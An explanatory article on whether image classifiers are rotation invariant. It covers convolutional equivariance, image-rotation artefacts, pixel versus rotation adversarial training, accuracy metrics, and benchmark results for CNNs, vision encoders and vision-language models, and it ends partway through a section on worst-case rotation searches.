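# Rotation invariance of image classifiers and whether adversarial training confers it

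## What rotation invariance and adversarial training are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It is rotation invariant if turning the picture leaves that label unchanged. People can easily recognize a cat in a moderately tilted photograph, but neural networks, the trained models that now do nearly all image classification, often mislabel turned pictures. A turn of even a few degrees can change the label, and the result depends heavily on the exact angle. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) credits Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard with first showing, in 2015, that small turns and shifts are enough to fool such networks.

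Adversarial training aims to make a classifier more reliable by altering each training picture in whatever way currently increases the network's error most, then training on the altered version. Researchers developed it to protect against changes to pixel values too faint for a person to notice. It works fairly well for that, so one might hope it would also help with rotated pictures. This is harder to check than it sounds, partly because "adversarial training" can also mean training on rotations chosen to cause errors, which is a different method.

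### Invariance and equivariance

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, define a classifier f as T-invariant if f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x, where T is a transformation such as a 20° rotation. The definition doesn't require correct predictions, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is invariant to every transformation.

Equivariance is a more general property than invariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming the input changes the output in a predictable way: f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a fixed operation on outputs. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that T′ need not be the same operation as T. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged, so f(Tx) = f(x).

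Whether a network should be equivariant or invariant depends on the task. In segmentation, the network labels every pixel ("road", "car", "tree"), so rotating the image should rotate the map of labels with it. In classification, the network gives the whole scene a single label, which should stay the same. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks*, a 2016 paper on building rotation into networks, draws this contrast. But a classifier needs invariance only at the end. Cohen and Welling observe that if its early features were already invariant, later layers could not detect whether those features were in the right arrangement, and a face with a sideways mouth would pass for a face. The usual design therefore keeps the inner layers equivariant and discards the position information in the last step.

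### What convolution supplies

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values they cover and adds up the products, producing a grid of scores called a feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount. For an image I and filter w, the score at position p is the sum over pixels y of I(y)·w(y − p). If the image shifts by t, the score becomes the sum of I(y − t)·w(y − p). Substituting y + t for y gives the sum of I(y)·w(y − (p − t)), which is the original score at position p − t. Averaging the feature map over all positions removes the effect of the shift.

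This holds only roughly in real networks, because they also shrink their feature maps, either by pooling (for example, keeping the largest value in each block of two) or by striding (applying the filter only at every second position). *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example. Keeping the larger value of each pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one step, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift of two steps matches the stride, so it would only shift the result.

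The strides multiply as the network gets deeper. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculate that the combined stride in one popular network is 60, so exact invariance should be expected for only one shift in 3,600. When they shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by a single pixel, the top label changed for up to 30% of images. Moving an ordinary crop by one pixel changed the label for between 5% and 14% of images in three common networks.

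For rotation, convolution doesn't supply even the rough version. Here is a filter that responds to vertical edges, with a patch of image that contains one, and the same patch after a quarter turn:

```
  filter          patch         patch, turned 90°
-1   0   1      0   0   1         1   1   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1         0   0   0
-1   0   1      0   0   1         0   0   0

        score:      3                 0
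```

On the upright patch, the three 1s sit under the three positive weights, so the filter outputs 3. After the rotation, they sit under −1, 0 and 1, so it outputs 0 even though the edge is still there.

No fixed rule T′ converts the old score into the new one. Changing the top middle pixel of the upright patch from 0 to 1 leaves the score at 3, because that pixel's weight is zero. But after the same anticlockwise quarter turn, the pixel lands under a −1, and the score is −1 instead of 0. T′ would therefore have to turn a score of 3 into both 0 and −1.

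In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) tested this point on the Sobel edge filter, a close relative of this filter. They ran all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels through it, coarsened the outputs, and computed how far the output for an image determines the output for the turned image, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely, in both directions). The Sobel filter scored 0.195 for a quarter turn. It scored 1 for a half turn, which only flips the sign of every value in the output (the patch above would go from 3 to −3). The Laplacian, a filter that looks the same after a quarter turn, scored 1 throughout.

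Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same result as applying the filter, rotated the opposite way, to the original image. A network as a whole would therefore be equivariant to rotation if it happened to learn rotated copies of its filters. Ordinary convolution does not force a network to learn these copies, but designers can build them in.

### Turning a digital image

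A rotation by an angle φ about the centre of the picture moves the pixel at (u, v) to

$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi .$$

Engstrom and colleagues then add a shift of a few pixels, and several later experiments do the same.

A quarter turn only rearranges the pixels. Any other angle sends most of them to places between the grid points, so for each pixel of the new picture, software computes where in the old picture its value should come from. For example, if the turn is 30° and the new pixel lies 10 steps to the right of the centre, its source is at (8.66, −5), between two pixels of the old grid. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closer pixel. Bilinear interpolation mixes the surrounding pixels in proportion to their closeness, here 34% of one and 66% of the other. Mixing blurs the picture a little, and copying leaves jagged edges. Edixhoven,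 Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, noticed that nearest-neighbour interpolation affected their networks' performance and switched to bilinear, whereas Kamath and colleagues use nearest-neighbour. The choice of interpolation alone may explain small differences between accuracy figures from different papers.

The corners are a bigger problem. Rotating a square picture inside a square frame pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles in their place. Most experimenters fill the triangles with black. Some fill them with a mirror image of the nearby content, and Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained with one kind of filling loses a lot of accuracy when tested with the other. Edixhoven and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both training and testing, so that the border looks the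 same at every angle. This removes about a fifth of the picture's area. One can also crop to the largest upright rectangle that contains no empty space, which removes half the area of a square picture rotated by 45°.

A network can sometimes detect the angle of a rotated photograph even after the black triangles at its corners are cropped out. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated, and found that some of them learned to read the angle from the faint 8×8 block pattern left by JPEG compression, which rotates with the content. In tests of invariance, the concern is instead that side effects of rotation hurt the network. A classifier that seems to fail because of the rotation may be failing because of the black triangles or the missing corners. Engstrom and colleagues tested part of this by enlarging the canvas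 before rotating the image, so that nothing left the frame, and found that their networks remained highly vulnerable.

### Which rotations should count

Three collections of labelled images come up often. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224×224 pixels.

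Full rotation invariance is a mistake on MNIST because a 6 turned by 180° is a 9, and a classifier that gives both the same label must get one of them wrong. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, a 2021 paper on networks that can give up part of their equivariance during training, includes a test with these digits. Its network learned to label a 6 as "6" when it was turned by up to 90° either way, and as "9" beyond that. The confusion is worse with the printed digits of house numbers than with handwriting, and *Learning Equivariant Representations*, a 2020 thesis, leaves both digits out of some of its tests.

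Rotating a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but pictures in CIFAR-10 are mostly upright, so their orientation helps a classifier identify what they show. The partly equivariant networks in the 2021 paper consistently beat fully equivariant ones on CIFAR-10. By contrast, the orientation of tissue under a microscope is arbitrary, an example Edixhoven and colleagues use, and a label that depends on it is an error.

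A common compromise is to ask for invariance only over a limited range. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) want the prediction to stay fixed only under transformations that would not change a person's label. Their experiments use rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, the same range that Engstrom and colleagues use on MNIST and CIFAR-10. So a claim that a network is or isn't rotation invariant is not very informative unless it includes the range.

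### Training against pixel changes

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x + δ in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, the usual ε is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. Changes this small are hard to see, but an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a different amount, and together these changes can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy.

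The standard account of how to train against such changes comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They look for network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where y is the correct label, S is the set of permitted changes (here the ℓ∞ ball), and the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For a fixed network, find the permitted change that does the most harm. Then adjust the network so that the average of these worst losses goes down, and repeat.

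Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that is outside the ball. On CIFAR-10 they take 7 steps of size 2 from a random starting point, with ε = 8. Without the projection, a value that began at its original level and moved the same way at every step would change by 14 levels. The projection limits the change to 8.

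PGD could in principle miss a much worse change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search finds something near the worst case. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, 7.9 percentage points higher.

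All of this is pixel adversarial training. It involves no rotation at any point.

### Training against rotations

Rotation adversarial training keeps the min-max formula but changes the set S. The inner search runs over angles, usually together with small shifts, and the network trains on the transformed image with the highest loss. Gradient steps are poor at finding high-loss angles, so Engstrom and colleagues use a cruder search called worst-of-k. With k = 10, they draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training image, run the network on all ten, and train on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower.

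Rotation augmentation is a related method that takes less computation. It rotates each training image once by a random angle, without searching for the worst one, so it is not adversarial. It is the natural baseline for worst-of-10, because the search is only useful if it gives better results than random rotation.

The two kinds of adversarial training deal with pixel changes of very different sizes. Rotating a 224-pixel ImageNet picture by 1° (about 0.01745 radians) moves the content at the middle of an edge, 112 pixels from the centre, by 112 × 0.01745, or roughly 2 pixels. If a sharp black-and-white boundary runs through that spot, pixels next to it flip from 0 to 255, whereas pixel adversarial training allows each pixel to change by at most 8. With bilinear interpolation, a turn of about one sixtieth of a degree is enough to change a pixel there by 8.

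The contrast is weaker for smaller images but still present. Rotating a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image by one degree moves its edge by only 0.28 of a pixel, but this still changes a pixel on a sharp boundary by about 71 levels, nine times the budget. So for images with sharp boundaries, the ℓ∞ ball contains essentially none of the rotations that anybody tests. Rotation also cannot produce the finely tuned noise that PGD finds, because it has only one adjustable parameter.

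A network might still learn something from the noise in pixel adversarial training that helps it classify rotated images, or something that hurts. The arithmetic shows only that any benefit would be a side effect.

### Four ways of scoring a classifier

Papers on rotation report several different quantities, sometimes under similar names. A toy example keeps them apart. Suppose a classifier labels four images at five angles, as follows:

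| True label | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| ship | airplane | ship | ship | ship | airplane |
| truck | car | car | car | car | car |

Clean accuracy looks only at the unturned images. Three of the four labels in the 0° column are right, so it is 75%.

Random-rotation accuracy is the share of images classified correctly when each is rotated by an angle drawn at random from a stated range. With these five angles equally likely, the accuracy is 60%, since 12 of the 20 entries are correct.

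Worst-case accuracy, or grid accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right at every angle tried. Only the cat meets this standard, since the classifier gets the dog wrong at one angle, so the worst-case accuracy is 25%.

Kamath and colleagues use the rate of invariance, which is the share of cases in which a classifier gives the turned image the same label it gave the unturned one, whether or not that label is correct. Here that is 17 of 20, or 85%. The classifier gives the truck the same wrong label every time, so all of the truck's cases count as invariant.

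The same classifier therefore scores anywhere from 25% to 85%. Similar gaps also occur in practice, and not only with rotation. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured how often labels stay the same under small shifts, for both random and worst-case shifts. With a shift size of nine pixels, a random shift left the label given by DINOv2, a large vision model, unchanged 95.9% of the time, but only 84.2% of images kept the same label under every permitted shift.

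Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many transformations one tries. Engstrom and colleagues test 31 angles with 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image. Adding combinations can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it, so a grid gives an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

The rate of invariance needs the most care, because it can fall while a classifier improves. Suppose that after further training the toy classifier recognises the truck at −15°, 0° and 15°, but still labels it "car" at −30° and 30°. Clean accuracy rises from 75% to 100% and random-rotation accuracy from 60% to 75%, while worst-case accuracy stays at 25%. The rate of invariance, however, drops from 85% to 75%.

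## How accuracy changes with the angle

The most direct way to test rotation invariance is to rotate every test image by the same angle, measure the network's accuracy, and repeat at other angles. For a network trained on upright images, accuracy typically stays nearly constant for the first few degrees, then falls steeply and remains low over much of the full 360 degrees.

Kamath and colleagues tested VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10. It classified 92.89% of the unrotated test images correctly, but only 33.99% when they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 180° in either direction. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so a network that kept its full accuracy up to 52° either way and guessed beyond that would have the same average. Actual accuracy doesn't drop so abruptly, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the range of angles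 over which the network works.

### Single angles and ranges of angles

Kamath and colleagues present most of their results as a "rotation invariance profile", which is easy to mistake for a curve of accuracy by angle. The point at θ = 60° on a profile is not the result of turning images by 60°. It is the rate of invariance when each image turns by a random angle between −60° and 60°. If a(φ) is the share of labels that survive a turn of exactly φ, the profile is

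$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\theta}\int_{-\theta}^{\theta} a(\varphi)\, d\varphi .$$

Each point therefore includes all the smaller angles, where the network does well. Imagine a network that keeps every label up to 30° and only a fifth of them beyond that:

| | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels kept at exactly this angle | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Profile over the range up to this angle | 100% | 60% | 47% | 33% |

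The collapse just after 30° looks like a gentle slope in the profile, and a recovery at one angle would be even harder to see. If this network kept its label for 60% of pictures within 10° of upside down instead of 20%, the profile at 180° would rise by only about 2 points.

Every profile starts at 100%, because a range of zero leaves the image unrotated. For the standard VGG16, the two accuracy figures limit where the profile can end. The predicted label stays the same after rotation if it is correct both times, or if the network makes the same mistake both times. The network misclassifies only 7.11% of unrotated images, so its rate of invariance can differ from its random-rotation accuracy by at most 7.11 percentage points. Its profile must therefore fall from 100% at 0° to between 27% and 41% at 180°.

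### Why the curve falls

The lower accuracy on rotated images comes mainly from the training data. Kamath and colleagues also trained VGG16 with rotation augmentation over the whole circle, and it correctly classified 85.00% of unrotated images and 83.78% of randomly rotated ones. The gap between the two shrank from 58.9 points to 1.2, although the rotated images had the same black corners and the same jagged edges from nearest-neighbour interpolation as before. These side effects of rotation therefore do little to reduce accuracy when the network has trained on them.

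They could still confuse a network that has never met them. The black corners in particular grow quickly. When a square picture turns by φ inside a frame of the same size, the share of the frame left empty is

$$\frac{\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi - 1}{\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi + 1}$$

for angles up to 90°. This gives 4% at 5°, 10% at 15°, 15% at 30° and a maximum of 17% at 45°, after which the corners shrink again. They may well contribute to the first part of the fall, but they can't explain errors at 90°, where they are gone. Some experimenters remove them: *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, a 2026 paper on reading angles from a network's features, describes turning photographs in steps of 1° and cropping each one to its centre, because the blank areas could have affected the results.

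Interpolation effects similarly appear within a few degrees and disappear at 90°, 180° and 270°, so these angles best isolate the effect of orientation. Networks trained on upright photographs still lose accuracy at these angles, more than people do, as the comparison below describes.

A digit classifier can recover some accuracy near 180° because a handwritten 0, 1 or 8 looks much the same upside down, although 6s and 9s turn into each other. Photographs taken from directly above can also look natural at any angle. How much accuracy recovers at 180° therefore depends on the test images, and we can infer little about photographs of dogs from a result for digits.

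### Training on turned images

Rotation augmentation raises accuracy mostly at the angles it covers. Kamath and colleagues compared a VGG16 trained on rotations of up to 60° either way with one trained on rotations of up to 180°. The 60° network's profile is lower, and the network is less invariant to large rotations, as expected, because two thirds of the circle lies outside its training range.

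Training on the wider range of angles lowered clean accuracy from 92.89% to 85.00%, so the error rate on upright images more than doubled, from 7% to 15%. One likely reason is that upright orientation helps to identify the objects in CIFAR-10, and full augmentation makes this clue useless. Another is that the network rarely trains on upright images. If the angles are uniform over the circle, only about one training image in 180 is within a degree of upright.

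Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often images are turned. If a share p of the images arrive at random angles and the rest are upright, the standard network's accuracy is 92.89 − 58.90p and the augmented network's is 85.00 − 1.22p. The two are equal at p = 0.137, so the augmented network makes fewer mistakes when more than about one image in seven arrives at a random angle. A collection of holiday photographs may have fewer turned images than that, but every microscope slide image counts as randomly turned.

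Augmentation can reduce clean accuracy. Kamath and colleagues found that it can also reduce robustness to small pixel changes, which matters when combining augmentation with adversarial training.

### People and networks at quarter turns

The best-known comparison with people is now mostly of historical interest. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed photographs to people in a laboratory and to three networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). They degraded the photographs in twelve ways, such as adding noise, lowering the contrast, or rotating them by 90°, 180° or 270°. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and all twelve totalled 82,880 trials.

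The experimenters tried to compare people and networks fairly. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, so both people and networks chose among 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. A network's answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest total probability. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, which limits further processing by the brain.

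People were more robust than all three networks to most of the degradations. The margin was small for low contrast and larger for rotation, blur and noise. As the images got harder, the networks increasingly favoured a few categories, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly.

But the networks in this comparison had no special training on rotated images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch on each of several degradations, including rotation, each beat people by a large margin on the degradation it had trained on. The benefit rarely carried over to other degradations, and training on one sometimes reduced accuracy on another. A network trained on one type of noise performed close to chance on another type that looks much the same to people. None of this training was adversarial, but the results are a reason to doubt that training on pixel noise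 will improve accuracy on rotated images.

Networks do better against people in later comparisons. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 study with 90 participants and 85,120 trials, found that the best models had overtaken people on most of its sets of distorted images, though they still made different mistakes from people. Rotation may be an exception. *LAION-C* (2025) compares people with newer models on six harder distortions, such as mosaics and pasted stickers, but none is a rotation. The best models match or beat the best human observer on them. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses the 2018 trials, including those with rotation, to study which categories people and networks mix up.

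### Sensitivity to an infinitesimal turn

A sweep of angles has to start somewhere, and the choice of step size and interpolation affects the result. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measure how fast a network's output begins to change as the image starts to turn. For a classifier f that gives a list of class scores, the Lie derivative with respect to rotation is

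$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{d\varphi}\, f(R_\varphi x)\Big|_{\varphi=0},$$

where R_φ turns the image x by φ. If the output is itself a picture-like map of features, one turns it back by φ before taking the derivative, so that only departures from equivariance count. Squaring the derivatives of all the outputs, averaging them, and then averaging over images gives the local equivariance error. A network with two outputs that change at rates of 3 and −4 per radian has an error of (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 on that image. A perfectly invariant one scores 0.

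The derivative also makes it possible to find which layers are to blame. For an early layer h followed by a later layer g, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{L}(g\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}g)(h(x)) + dg\,\big(\mathcal{L}h(x)\big).$$

The first term is the error that the later layer adds. The second is the earlier layer's error after it passes through the later layer, which can shrink or magnify it.

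Using this breakdown, Gruver and colleagues traced most of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid of pixels shows up as a false, coarser pattern. For example, seven waves across a row of eight pixels produce the same values as a single wave running the other way. If the picture moves to the right, the false wave moves to the left, so later layers receive misleading information about the movement. Shrinking a feature map can cause aliasing, and so can setting negative values to zero between layers, because this creates sharp kinks. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation as for shifts, even though convolution protects against shifts but not rotations.

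Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them, and they have no built-in equivariance to shifts. More accurate models tended to have lower equivariance error, for rotation as well as shifts. Among models of equal accuracy, there was no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. For shifts, larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it.

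This is good evidence that networks can learn some equivariance from data, but it covers only tiny rotations of upright photographs. If the derivative were zero for every image at every angle, the network would be invariant to all rotations, because a large rotation is a series of tiny ones. But a score can have a derivative of zero at upright and still change at larger angles. For instance, 3cos(4φ) has a derivative of zero at φ = 0 but drops from 3 to −3 by 45°.

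The learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar data. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and highest on medical images unlike anything in ImageNet. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. A transformer can learn to handle rotations of any angle if its training includes them. After further training on MNIST digits rotated by up to 180° in either direction, one transformer misclassified only 1.14% of rotated test digits.

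### Features of recent vision models

Many current systems build on a vision encoder, a large network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested four such encoders in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images to captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and the fourth is the visual part of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. They gave each encoder an image of a written character and a rotated copy, then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of features, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

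Similarity was high up to about 30° and then declined for all four encoders. It dropped most steeply for DINOv2 and stayed relatively high at larger angles for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The decline was steady for English letters but uneven for characters from less familiar scripts, perhaps because some of them look partly the same after rotation. The corners left empty by rotation can't explain the decline, because they were filled with white to match the background.

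High similarity is not the same as a stable label. If the features of two different characters are also very similar, a small change may be enough to confuse them. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault either, because a classifier that uses the features can learn to ignore whatever encodes the angle. To find out how much the features reveal about the angle, Qiu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the features, to tell which of nine angles separated the two images. Guessing would give 11.1%. On scripts that the probes had not trained on, they scored as follows:

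| Encoder | 10° | 30° | 50° | 80° | 90° | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.0% | 94.7% | 82.4% | 97.3% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 78.4% | 64.1% | 93.5% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 89.4% | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 71.5% | 64.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 78.3% |

The ranking fits the similarity curves. DINOv2's features change most as the image turns, and the probe predicts the angle best from them. None of the four encoders is close to fully invariant, since the probe could not predict the angle from fully invariant features.

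The near-perfect scores at 90° may be partly an artefact. It is the only one of the nine rotations that needs no interpolation, so unusually clean strokes could make it easier to identify. It also has only one neighbouring angle to be confused with, but so does 10°, where the scores are lower.

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested whether features could distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image, mostly with three-dimensional objects. Transformers trained only to predict class labels did worse than CLIP and DINOv2, possibly because that training rewards a network for discarding an object's pose. The middle layers usually did better than the last ones. Designers of equivariant networks aim for roughly this arrangement, though here it emerged from training.

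Vision-language models seem to recognise turned objects well. Qiu and colleagues showed six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, a picture together with a turned copy and asked them to name the object from seven options. All six were right for every photograph and for at least 94% of sketches. But a model could answer from the upright picture alone, which weakens this evidence. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) includes a better test, which gives models only one image of a string of text, either the original or a version turned by 180°. Many could read both versions, but their accuracy was close to zero when they saw only the original and had to predict what it would say after the turn.

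### Telling which way up an image is

Recognising a rotated object and detecting its rotation are different abilities, and to some extent they conflict. The output of a fully invariant model contains no information about the angle of rotation. A model can therefore classify rotated images very well but fail a test of orientation.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested orientation with photographs turned anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The model has to choose which of the four it is looking at, so guessing gives 25%. On the 50 photographs in the smaller of their two sets, the results without extra help were:

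| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The human scores are high partly because Niu and colleagues discarded any photograph that two or more of their three human judges got wrong. The stronger models usually recognised upright and upside-down photographs but confused the two quarter turns. In a separate test with only quarter turns, GPT-4o answered "anticlockwise" for 507 of 600 photographs, although only half had been turned that way.

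Further training on 1,000 other photographs raised Qwen's accuracy on upside-down images to about 80%. On quarter turns its accuracy swung back and forth, rising at 90° as it fell at 270°. Quarter turns improved with a voting method, which turns each photograph by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model about all four versions, subtracts the added angle from each answer, and takes a majority vote. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, which GPT-4o handles well. With voting, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65% to 88% at 90° and from 21% to 86% at 270°, but slipped from 87% to 86% on upright photographs and from 85% to 80% on upside-down ones. The method needs four queries per image.

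These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. Judging the size of a rotation still seems difficult for at least one later model. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two views of an object on a turntable, so the object turns about its vertical axis and the image stays upright. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether the object had turned, but only 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People scored 88.9% on the second question, and guessing would score 33.3%. In three open models, linear probes recovered the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did, so part of the problem is that the answers do not use all the information the models encode.

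A system that can find an image's upright position can also become invariant to rotation by turning each image upright before classifying it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) applies this idea by trying several versions of an image and choosing the one that a large pretrained model rates as most typical. In a test with eight possible rotations, accuracy was 72.1% with this method, 72% with augmented training, and 73.2% with both. The method avoids retraining the classifier, but it has to score several versions of every image.

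### What an average curve hides

An accuracy curve shows how many images a network classifies correctly at each angle, but not which ones. Suppose two networks both classify 80% of images correctly at each of five angles, so their curves are identical flat lines. If the first network misclassifies the same fifth of the images at every angle, its worst-case accuracy is 80%. If the second misclassifies a different fifth at each angle, it gets every image wrong at one of the angles, and its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

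A plot of average accuracy against angle can hide failures on individual images, however many angles are tested. One image may be misclassified only between, say, 11° and 13°, while others fail in different narrow ranges. Averaging over thousands of images blends these failures into a smooth curve where no angle stands out. Finding them requires a separate search over angles for each image.

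## Searching for the angle that fools a classifier

The standard search for such failures comes from Engstrom and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2017 and took its final form in 2019. Their adversary tries to make the classifier mislabel each test image by rotating it up to 30° in either direction, then shifting it by up to roughly 10% of its size along each axis. For the study's ImageNet images, which are 299 pixels wide, the shift limit is 24 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues kept the limits small so that an altered image would still look much like the original.

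The most thorough of the three searches tries all 775 combinations in a grid of rotations and shifts. The grid has 31 angles, from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°, and five shifts along each axis, which on CIFAR-10 are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. It includes the unmodified image, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The other two searches need less computation. Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations, and the gradient search starts from one random combination and adjusts the angle and shifts step by step to raise the loss.

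With ordinary training, a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored as follows under random transformations and under the grid:

| | Clean | Random turn and shift | Worst turn and shift | Random turn only | Worst turn only | Worst shift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 95.68% | 70.98% | 89.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 66.17% |
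| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 67.90% | 44.98% | 60.42% |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy drops from nearly 93% to under 3% on this test, below the 10% a program would get by giving every picture the same label.

Rotation alone lowers accuracy more than shifting alone on all three datasets, but much less than the two together. The difference is largest on MNIST. At least 60.78% of the digits are classified correctly under every turn and every shift tested separately (70.98 + 89.80 − 100), but only 26.02% are under all the combinations. So at least a third of the digits are misclassified only when both turned and shifted. The "worst turn only" column is the one that bears on rotation invariance.

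Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which shift the image content. When Engstrom and colleagues left the crops out, worst-case accuracy over rotations fell further, to 18.34% on CIFAR-10 and 34.17% on ImageNet. Training on shifted images therefore seems to help a little with rotation. Some of the ImageNet drop may reflect a weaker network, since clean accuracy also fell by 5 points.

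### Why the worst angle is so much worse than a random one

The CIFAR-10 network is 75.36% accurate when images are rotated at random, and 24.71% accurate when each image is rotated to the worst of 31 angles for that image. If the network misclassified the same images at every angle, the two figures would be equal. If its errors at the 31 angles were independent, it would classify only about 0.02% of images (0.7536³¹) correctly at all of them. The measured 24.71% is well away from both extremes, which suggests that some images are much more fragile than others, but that different angles also cause errors on different images.

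The same figures suggest that bad angles are common enough to turn up by chance, without an attacker searching for them. On CIFAR-10, 67.91% of images are fragile, meaning the classifier gets them right when upright but wrong at some angle (92.62 − 24.71). The classifier gets 24.64% of randomly rotated images wrong. Images that are already wrong when upright account for at most 7.38 points of that, which leaves at least 17.26 points for the fragile images. On average, a fragile image therefore fails at 25% or more of the angles in the range. The same calculation gives about 26% for ImageNet and 13% for MNIST.

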